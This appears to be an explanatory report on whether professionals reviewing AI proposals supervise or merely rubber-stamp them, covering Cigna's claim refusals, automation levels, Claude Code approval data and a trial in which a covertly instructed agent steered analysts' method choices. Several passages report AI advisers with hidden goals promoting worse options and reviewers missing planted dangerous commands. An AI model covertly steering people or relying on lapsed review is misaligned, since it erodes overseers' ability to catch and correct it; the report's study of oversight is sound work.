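# Supervision and delegation when AI systems propose decisions in professional work

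## What separates supervising an AI from delegating to it

In many workplaces, an AI system now drafts a decision and a qualified person approves it. A radiologist signs a report that software wrote, a developer merges code from a coding agent, and a claims doctor confirms a refusal. Organisations usually call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop", and its purpose is to catch the system's mistakes. The records can look the same whether the person weighs each draft and changes the bad ones or approves whatever comes in.

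In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, reporting for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to reject more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take about 20 hours at that pace. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told the reporters. In a reply that ProPublica printed, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

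The software worked from diagnosis codes and was crude compared with a current AI model, but the division of labour is the same. Each refusal the program prepared was a *proposal*, meaning an output that names a decision or action and takes effect once a person approves it, or unless a person objects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A score that puts the chance of fraud at 30% is only a prediction, so someone still has to work out what to do about it, whereas "Refuse this claim" needs only a signature.

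The *reviewer* is the professional whose approval the organisation asks for, here the doctor. Under *supervision*, the reviewer judges each proposal and would change the wrong ones. Under *delegation*, the proposal determines the outcome, whether or not someone signs it. A *nominal review* exists on paper but does not change outcomes when proposals are wrong, so it amounts to delegation. If the reporters' account is right, Cigna's doctors were doing nominal reviews.

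Delegation can be acceptable. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) treats it as an ordinary relation within organisations, in which whoever delegates gains the other party's competence and gives up some direct control. Mateescu considers it legitimate as long as people authorise it, limit its scope, can follow what the system did, can contest the results and keep enough skill to judge them. *Open delegation*, which an organisation has decided on, recorded and limited, partly meets these conditions. A nominal review does not, because people outside the organisation assume the signature means that someone judged the decision.

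Mateescu also separates assistive systems, which leave action under direct human control, from agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf. This distinction is less helpful here. Cigna's program was assistive because a doctor had to submit the refusals, yet the program seems to have decided the claims.

### The levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between people and computers, at a time when systems were usually seen as either automated or not. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale the form most people now cite and applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A claims system, for example, might be highly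 automated in gathering records but only moderately automated in choosing what to do with a claim.

The table paraphrases the ten levels as they apply to choosing and carrying out an action. The last column adds an example from a claims desk where the computer favours refusing a claim.

| Level | What the computer does | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The claim waits |
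| 2 | Lists all the options | The claim waits |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The claim waits |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The claim waits |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The claim waits |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The refusal goes out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The refusal goes out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The refusal goes out |
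| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program selects the case for notice | The refusal goes out |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The refusal goes out |

Most professional review of AI proposals sits at level 5 or level 6, which engineers call management by consent and management by exception. The wording differs only slightly, but if a reviewer doesn't respond because they are ill, busy or distracted, proposals wait at level 5 and all go ahead at level 6.

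Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. The reviewer has time to examine 200, which include 10 of the wrong ones, and catches 8 of those. Under level 5, if the reviewer signs only proposals he or she has examined, 2 wrong proposals take effect and 800 proposals wait, 40 of them wrong. Under level 6, the 800 take effect automatically, so 42 wrong proposals take effect in total. The total is also 42 under level 5 if the reviewer signs the 800 without reading them. Requiring consent therefore protects people only if the reviewer is willing to let unexamined proposals wait, which in this example delays 760 good ones.

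The "loop" terms describe similar roles less precisely. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, people "in the loop" make decisions in real time and intervene where necessary. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and the person can step in, which is roughly level 6. "Out of the loop" means that the system runs without the person. Some writers use "over the loop" for the same watching role, while others use it for someone who sets the goals and limits and judges results in bulk. These terms all describe a person's position, and Cigna's doctors held the "in the loop" position.

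The ten-level scale has the same limit. Level 5 requires a doctor to submit a refusal before it goes out, but it doesn't specify what the doctor has read, understands or would reject. This is hardly the fault of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, which, according to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, was never meant to give the design guidance that critics wanted from the scale. Others object to using a single scale. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* includes the criticism that talk of levels assumes users lose control whenever automation increases. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should seek a lot of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt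 that the levels predict much about how people perform in complex workplaces. The level is still useful to someone judging a review because it shows when the reviewer had a chance to act.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, an agent, such as a division manager, investigates several possible projects and recommends one to a principal, such as a chief executive. The principal can also investigate the projects and can always overrule the agent.

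Both learn about the projects by spending effort. She becomes fully informed with probability *E*, he with probability *e*. When she is informed she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. When she is not and he is, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. On average that project is worth *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

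*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

The second term covers rubber-stamping, where the principal accepts the agent's recommendation although she keeps the right to overrule him. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. She has good reason to accept, because some of the projects would do real harm and, without information, she might well replace his choice with a worse one.

In the model, the principal gains (1 − *αe*)·*B* per unit from a small increase in checking, *E*. With a mediocre agent, say *e* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.6, the gain is 0.7*B*. With an excellent one, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.95, it is 0.145*B*, about a fifth as much. A sensible principal therefore checks a better agent less, which makes any particular bad recommendation more likely to get past her. Overload and urgency have a similar effect in the model because they make checking harder.

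Two refinements in the paper are relevant to AI review. First, an uninformed principal can still make some use of her veto. If one of the projects would lose money, she can refuse to sign until the agent gives her checkable information that rules it out. Second, Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, where a superior knows that a proposal is not the best one but lets it stand because little depends on it. A reviewer exercises authority by approving a mediocre draft only if she has read it, though her signature looks the same either way.

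The paper also describes an arrangement similar to the higher automation levels. Under "contingent delegation", the agent acts without approval, and the principal can stop him afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the loss exceeds the cost of reversing his decision, so smaller mistakes stand even when she notices them.

The analogy with AI is also weaker because Aghion and Tirole's agent has interests of his own. His favourite project brings him perks, a better career or less work, and he makes less effort when he expects the principal to interfere. Much of their case for delegating is that handing over the decision gives him a reason to find things out. An AI system does not prepare the next claim less thoroughly because a doctor rejected the last one, so a company cannot use that argument for delegating to AI.

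Proposals can still differ from what the principal wants without any self-interest behind them. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data and reported different, often opposing, conclusions that matched their personas. A majority of independent human experts passed 78% of the reports. Newer systems may be harder to sway. In one test in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), 11 of 20 runs with an anti-immigration prompt arrived at the same analysis as an agent with a pro-immigration one. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) suggests that framing may also have less effect when the user makes clear which analysis is wanted. In the model, *α* is fixed for each agent, so a manager could learn it over the years, but an AI system's *α* can shift with the prompt.

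Another difference probably matters more to a reviewer. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, so a recommendation to act is a sign that he knows something. Accepting his advice unread can therefore be sensible. That reasoning does not apply to a language model, which can produce an equally finished proposal whether or not it has the facts right.

### Telling the two apart

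One way to find out who is deciding is to count overrides, the proposals that a reviewer rejects or changes. Aghion and Tirole mention this as one measure of real authority, but they warn that agents hold back proposals they know will fail. A month with no overrides may also just be a month with no mistakes. Review time is no better on its own. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance, and ProPublica reported that company doctors complained they could not do a good job in that time. Even a doctor who used the full four minutes could spend them agreeing with the proposal.

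A better test is whether the outcome would have differed from the proposal if the proposal had been different or wrong. If it would have, the reviewer is supervising; otherwise, the organisation has delegated the decision. It isn't enough for the outcome to change along with the proposal. If Cigna's program had proposed paying a claim and the doctor had approved that with a click too, the patient would have fared better, but the program's proposal would still have determined the outcome.

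A proposal is "wrong" if it contains an error. "Different" applies to judgement calls, where several options are defensible. *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, studies these calls. Because there is no error to find in them, the test is whether the reviewer would have reached the same decision if the system had proposed another reasonable option.

A review can catch some errors and miss others. A doctor who sees only a screen of codes might notice a refusal with an impossible date, but cannot tell that the patient's history justified the test without opening the file. It is therefore more useful to ask which wrong proposals a reviewer would stop than whether the review works. Whether a review meets a legal definition of human involvement is a separate question. A former Cigna official said the company's lawyers had approved the idea of reviewing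 claims this way.

To supervise an AI, a reviewer must be more likely to change its proposals when they are wrong. Just changing some of them is not enough. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer rejects every tenth proposal without reading it. On average, this stops 5 of the wrong proposals and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so the reviewer is as likely to reject a correct proposal as a wrong one.

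*Automation bias* is a reviewer's tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. *Overreliance* is accepting a proposal that is wrong. People often use the terms interchangeably, but automation bias is a habit and overreliance is a result. A doctor who approves a correct refusal without reading it shows automation bias but does no harm in that case. Another doctor may read the whole file, find the system's mistaken reasoning convincing and sign, which is overreliance without automation bias.

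This report calls the opposite mistake a *false override*, which means rejecting or changing a correct proposal. It gets less attention because it looks like diligence. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 proposals would avoid overreliance entirely but make 950 false overrides.

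## How checking each proposal turns into relying on them

A reviewer who starts out supervising an AI system can end up delegating to it without anyone deciding to make that change. This usually happens in five stages. The table shows these stages for a lawyer who receives an AI system's recommendations on whether clients should sign or renegotiate office leases.

| Stage | What the lawyer does | Wrong recommendations she can still stop |
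|---|---|---|
| Redoing the work | Reads the lease, reaches her own view and compares | Any that she would not have made herself |
| Checking the doubtful parts | Looks up the clauses that seem odd or costly | Those where the mistake looks odd |
| Skimming | Reads the recommendation but not the lease | Those that contradict themselves or common sense |
| Approving by default | Signs unless something jars | A few absurd ones |
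| Intervening on alarm | Lets recommendations take effect and reacts to complaints or warnings | Those that someone else notices, often too late |

Real reviewers skip stages, return to earlier ones, or stay at one for years. The studies below each cover one or two stages, and none follows the same people through all five.

On paper, the first four stages are all level 5 on the automation scale, and only the last is level 6 or 7. An organisation that looks only at its written procedure will therefore miss most of the drift from checking proposals to relying on them.

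### What drives each step

The lawyer stops redoing the work after a run of correct proposals. Suppose she spends an hour on each of the first 20 leases and agrees with the system every time. Those 20 hours changed nothing, and other clients are waiting. But the run is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that is wrong on 5% of leases will get 20 in a row right about 36% of the time. She would need to see 59 correct proposals in a row to bring that chance below one in twenty. Later leases also have to resemble the ones she checked, and she can learn little from 20 ordinary leases about how the system will handle the first one with an unusual early termination clause.

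The reviewer goes from checking the doubtful parts to skimming because checking takes time. To check a suspicious rent figure, she has to open the lease, find the clause and read whatever qualifies it, which can take nearly as long as doing the job from scratch, while reading the recommendation takes a minute. Some of this time saving is justified, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. But checking only the doubtful parts works only if the mistakes look doubtful, and a language model's mistakes often don't.

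Skimming then turns into approval by default because missed errors seem to have no consequences. If the lawyer approves a bad recommendation, the client signs, and the clause she missed may cause trouble in four years or never. Rejecting a recommendation gives her more work that afternoon, and she may have to explain why she did it. Time quotas and fading skill also make her more likely to approve without checking. Once her review no longer changes any decisions, it only causes delay, and someone will sooner or later suggest removing it.

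### What a reviewer can learn from outcomes

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan use a mathematical model to show how far missing feedback can mislead even a careful reasoner. In the model, a doctor decides whether to biopsy each patient, using her own reading of the case and a machine's. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, so she estimates the probability that it is better. When the two disagree, she follows the machine if that probability is high and her own reading if it is low. Only a biopsy shows whether the patient was ill, so she revises her opinion of the machine only after doing one. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this "verification bias".

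Let *p* be the share of patients who need a biopsy, *a* the share of those patients for whom the machine recommends one, and *f* the share of the other patients for whom it wrongly does so. The subscripts B and W mark the values for a better and a worse machine. While the doctor follows the machine, the logarithm of the odds she gives to its being better changes, on average per patient, by

*p·a*·ln(*a*_B / *a*_W) − (1 − *p*)·*f*·ln(*f*_W / *f*_B)

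The first term is the trust she gains when biopsies find disease, and the second is the trust she loses when they find nothing. Neither term includes the patients the machine advises her not to biopsy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of the patients who need one and 10% of those who don't, while a worse machine does so for 70% and 30%. Each recommended biopsy that finds disease adds 0.25 to the doctor's log odds that she has the better machine, and each that finds nothing subtracts 1.10. If she does have the better machine and 100 patients in 1,000 need a biopsy, it recommends 180. Of these, 90 find disease and 90 find nothing, so her trust falls. She never learns that the machine was also right not to recommend a biopsy for 810 healthy patients.

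When her trust has fallen far enough, she goes back to her own readings and does biopsies that the machine advised against. Many of those find nothing, which suggests the machine was right, so her trust recovers and she starts following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the share of patients needing a biopsy is below a threshold, about 33% with these numbers, this cycle continues for ever, and the doctor never settles on the machine or dismisses it, even though it is better than she is. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), the press release for the paper, stresses this result because it means that people may keep overruling a good algorithm even if they have no inherent mistrust of machines.

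The model's other failure matters more to someone worried about overreliance. Suppose the machine is less accurate than the doctor, and 700 patients in 1,000 need a biopsy. It recommends 580 biopsies, and 490 of them find disease. The doctor sees advice that is right 84% of the time, so her trust grows. The machine has also missed 210 ill patients, but she doesn't find out because nobody does a biopsy on them. Above a second threshold, about 65% here, she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is.

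Missing feedback can make a reviewer trust the system too much or too little, depending on which mistakes stay hidden. At a claims desk, for example, a reviewer who approves a wrongful refusal won't learn of the mistake if the patient doesn't complain, so the system will seem more accurate than it is.

The doctor in the model is idealised. She knows how accurate a better and a worse machine would be, she never tires, and the machine's quality stays fixed. She also never does a biopsy just to test the machine, because each patient matters too much. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the same failures remain if she is moderately biased against the machine.

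### Doctors who could see the outcomes

Showing reviewers the outcome of each case may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered, even if the patient was untreated. The labels were wrong, since both groups responded identically.

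In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

The second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that did nothing, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at about 68 and 47, when the correct rating was zero.

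The labels probably misled the doctors partly by affecting which results they saw. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, and saw about 19 and 12 of them recover, respectively. The recovery rate was the same, but the doctors had more successes to remember from the "high" group. They did have evidence against the useless drug, since in the second experiment they left an average of about 19 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered anyway.

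Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This justifies their treatment choices better than their ratings of the drug, because they had just seen its results. The effect may also have little to do with AI, since the same team had earlier found it among internet users whose instructions did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI system. A single-session experiment can't show how doctors' habits change over months.

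In the first experiment, the doctors' general attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did their views of how reliable this system was. Surveying staff about their trust in AI may therefore be a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

### Approvals and interruptions in software

The best field data on drift come from software, where coding tools record each approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing code and running commands. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

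More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Auto-approval seems to have increased partly in response to good results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among all users, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

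The figures have other possible explanations. New users may approve each action because they haven't changed the settings yet, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The data on experience also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the beginning.

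Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives figures on how well people review what they are asked to approve. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a particular command, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show that anyone has stopped reading them. Comparing commands with plans is more informative. Plans come up less often, and they involve choices that developers care about and can judge. Many of the rejections may reflect a preference for another approach, but they do show that users can still say no. A person can evidently come to rely on one kind of proposal without checking it while still reviewing another.

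Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out what the prompts caught. The testers knew that someone was assessing them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

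The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing of their own, and developers might take more care with their own code. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Still, artificial conditions alone probably don't explain such a low catch rate, and the drop between the early and late figures is what one would expect if approving harmless commands becomes a habit.

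A week after publishing these results, Anthropic stopped asking users by default to approve each action in new sessions on its individual and team plans. The company sells Claude Code, and customers get more work out of an agent that stops less often for approval, so it had a commercial interest in finding that the prompts did little good.

### Monitoring or a loss of review

Anthropic takes the February figures to mean that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of their attention, especially if approval prompts catch as little as the tester study suggests. But many of these users may have stopped reviewing altogether, and may interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching errors.

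Users' reasons for interrupting partly support the second reading. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Smaller shares came from users who had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns in 100.

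Anthropic's other customers, who build their own agents on its models, also had less human involvement in harder work. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, so here too people may be monitoring the agent instead. But people who monitor an agent need some sign that they should step in, and on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than its users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A user who waits for its questions will miss the mistakes it makes confidently, without asking.

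Counting interruptions can't show which of the two readings is right. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 turns out of 1,000, and 50 of the 1,000 contain a serious mistake. If 40 of the interruptions fall on those 50 turns, the user catches 80% of the serious mistakes. If the interruptions fall at random, the user catches only four or five. To tell these cases apart, someone has to establish afterwards which turns were wrong, or plant errors and see whether the user catches them.

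Unless the damage is easy to undo, a user supervises better by stopping a bad command before it runs than by reading about it in an error report. It would also help to follow the same developers on similar tasks as they approve more automatically. If the number of faults in the finished software doesn't rise, they have probably found a better way to review. If faults rise while interruptions hold steady, their supervision has weakened in a way that the interruption rate doesn't measure.

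Other professions should be careful about copying the developers' move from approving each step to monitoring. Code can fail a test within minutes, which alerts a developer who is only monitoring the agent. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and that the move away from approving each step may be slower there or take another form. The lawyer with the leases has no test to run, so if she moves to monitoring, she may see no sign of a mistake until a tenant and a landlord are in dispute.

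### Bankers and radiologists

Fieldwork in a bank and a hospital suggests that drift also depends on how a group works. Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, spent two years studying four groups in an investment bank and found that they validated financial analyses in two ways. Anthony was interested in "black boxing", where experts trust an analytical tool without understanding how it works. A banker who does this can still notice that a valuation looks too high, but will find it much harder to notice when a plausible valuation rests on an assumption that doesn't fit the company.

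The hospital study shows in more detail what keeps professionals checking. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months, the radiologists made more than 1,000 diagnoses, with and without AI tools. One tool marked possible nodules in lung scans, another marked suspicious areas in mammograms, and the third estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. None of the tools provided reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI result, which differed from their opinion in most of the cases observed.

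Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds because of the tool. When it marked something they had not, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his diagnosis. They thought the extra time was worthwhile because they knew how easily they could miss a nodule, and the tool sometimes found one. They had also come to depend on it. When the results failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, telephoned, put the case aside and only reluctantly finished the report without the results.

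The breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day and averaged under three minutes on each. Their tool flagged many areas that they had already judged harmless, and they dismissed most of its marks after a cursory look. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. The radiologists who assessed bone age had a simpler task and were less rushed, but they had only one X-ray and a textbook of standard images to compare it with. They could rarely work out why the tool disagreed by looking at the same images again, so they usually kept their first answer.

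Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things made the difference: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The feedback problem also arose at the hospital. In one case, the mammogram tool had not marked an area that worried a radiologist. A week later, after more images, a colleague judged the area benign, which was consistent with the tool's result. But without long-term patient outcomes, neither the radiologists nor the researchers could tell whether ignoring the tool had done good or harm.

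The paper argues that when professionals open an AI result without engaging with it, the arrangement is "much closer to automation". That is true of a radiologist who accepts the result without thinking. But in most of the breast and bone-age cases the paper describes, the radiologists ignored the result and kept their own judgement, so they had not delegated anything. Like the lawyer who skims, they had stopped checking, but they already had their own answer, whereas a reviewer who starts from the AI's draft does not.

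## When the AI's proposal settles a question with no single right answer

A reviewer who starts from the AI's draft can still catch a mistake in it, but many professional decisions require a judgement call even when the draft has no mistakes. The lawyer with the leases may read an early termination clause correctly and still have to decide whether it is bad enough to reopen negotiations and risk losing the office. Some competent lawyers would sign and others would renegotiate.

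The usual measures of review don't work for such choices. Nobody can calculate a *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer stops or corrects, when none of the proposals is wrong. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), point out that research on overreliance has the same gap, because it assumes that every decision has a right answer. An analyst might read every line of the code an AI system wrote, confirm the calculations and agree with the reason for each step. But the system has still chosen the method if she never considered the other reasonable one.

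Judgement calls probably make up a growing share of expert work as AI systems improve at the parts people can check. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* reports that, among six models given 40 statistical programming tasks, those that could run and revise their own code succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 84% for those that only wrote it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, warns that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgement calls its author barely considered.

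### A trial with a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the researchers' own summary of their trial, starts from the common assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions. To test this, Herdağdelen and colleagues had 50 professional analysts work on a business question with Claude Code. The analysts practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), all of them had passed a test of the subject, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

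The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative, Greenfields, which ran a voluntary advisory service. About 40% of its members had enrolled. The board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and would extend it only if productivity rose by about 3% to 4%. It had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to submit an estimate of the effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

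To reach their result, the analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. The table lists each choice with the kind of consideration that might settle it.

| Decision | One option | The other option | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | Whether extra yield counts if farmers spent more to get it |
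| Method of comparison | Compare enrolled farms with the rest, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much each group changed after enrolment (difference-in-differences) | Whether enrolled farms were already better in ways the data don't show |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership | Whether the board cares about results so far or about a wider roll-out |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production | Whether the service is for farmers or for total output |
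| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue | How far the estimate is from the threshold, and how certain it is |

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts guessed that the agent had these instructions.

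Because a coin flip decided which measure each agent favoured, analysts whose agents favoured yield per hectare were, on average, like those whose agents favoured yield per unit of cost. Any large difference in what the two groups chose must therefore come from the agent. Without the coin flip, agreement between analyst and agent would be weak evidence of the agent's influence, because the two might share a view anyway.

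### How one choice can cross the board's threshold

One example is how to measure productivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farms in the service harvest 5,300 kilograms per hectare and comparable farms harvest 5,000. The service has then raised productivity by 6% as measured by yield per hectare, well above the board's threshold.

The advisers may also have persuaded farmers to buy better seed and more fertiliser. If enrolled farms spend $1,040 per hectare and the others $1,000, enrolled farms produce about 5.10 kilograms per dollar and the others 5.00. That is a gain of 1.9%, so the service fails on this measure.

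Both calculations are correct. An analyst could defend the first by saying that the cooperative's land is fixed and members want bigger harvests from it, or the second by saying that a farm hasn't become more productive if it gets a bigger harvest by using more fertiliser. The choice depends on what the cooperative is for, which she can't determine from the data.

The method of comparison can matter as much. Suppose the enrolled farms already harvested 3% more per hectare before they joined, for reasons nobody recorded. A comparison of current harvests still gives 6%, while difference-in-differences removes the earlier lead and gives about 2.9%, just under the threshold. But if the earlier lead came from one lucky harvest, it would have faded anyway, and 2.9% would be too low. 新智元 reports that in the trial, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

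### What the analysts chose

On the four choices of method, the analysts picked their agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%.

The paper's main measure is the effect of the agent's lean, meaning how much more often analysts chose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The effect was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). Assuming nobody chose an option because the agent had opposed it, about 72 of every 100 decisions would have gone whichever way the coin fell. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and about half of those matched the coin by luck. Adding these 14 to the 72 gives the 86% of decisions that matched the coin.

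When analysts had already taken a side and the agent then argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time. That is 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed with them (p < 0.001), which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed. This result probably rests on far fewer decisions than the first one, because in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

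The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, so the result falls short of the usual 5% standard. Herdağdelen and colleagues also measured how often analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. A lean raised that share by 23 points, but the evidence is weaker still (p = 0.110). The trial could not measure either effect precisely because each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four choices of method.

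The analysts did not keep control of the recommendation, because the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate, and most people who find an effect of 6% will recommend a service that needed 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict, but the mechanism is unsurprising. A manager who reviews only the recommendation gets involved after most of the decision has been made.

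### Repeated arguments and felt ownership

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, so inattention does not explain the result. Of the analysts, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These figures are easy to overstate. 新智元 reports that only 15% *admitted* where their views came from, but an analyst asked why she chose difference-in-differences will naturally give a reason for the method and leave out who suggested it. Textbooks also give the standard arguments for the method, so some analysts would have given them without an agent. The near-verbatim answers are better evidence of borrowing. The analysts also had some claim to ownership, since they ran the session, could have refused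 any option, and submitted the report under their own names.

An organisation can't learn much about an AI agent's influence by asking the people it influenced. Analysts who went the way the AI agent leaned every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. The Transmitter recounts an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students acknowledged the price's influence, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

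People also judge influence poorly when an adviser intends to mislead them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. In the financial scenarios, advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised people's preference for it by up to 38 percentage points. Between 79% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful on financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. The gap suggests that a few people noticed something. A careful reader could find an error in that experiment, though, because the promoted option really was worse. Claude Code made an honest case for a reasonable method, so the analysts had less to notice.

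### Persuasion or deference

One could object that the analysts did nothing wrong, since they accepted a good argument from a competent colleague, as professionals do every day. Someone who has no strong view on whether to weight farms equally loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

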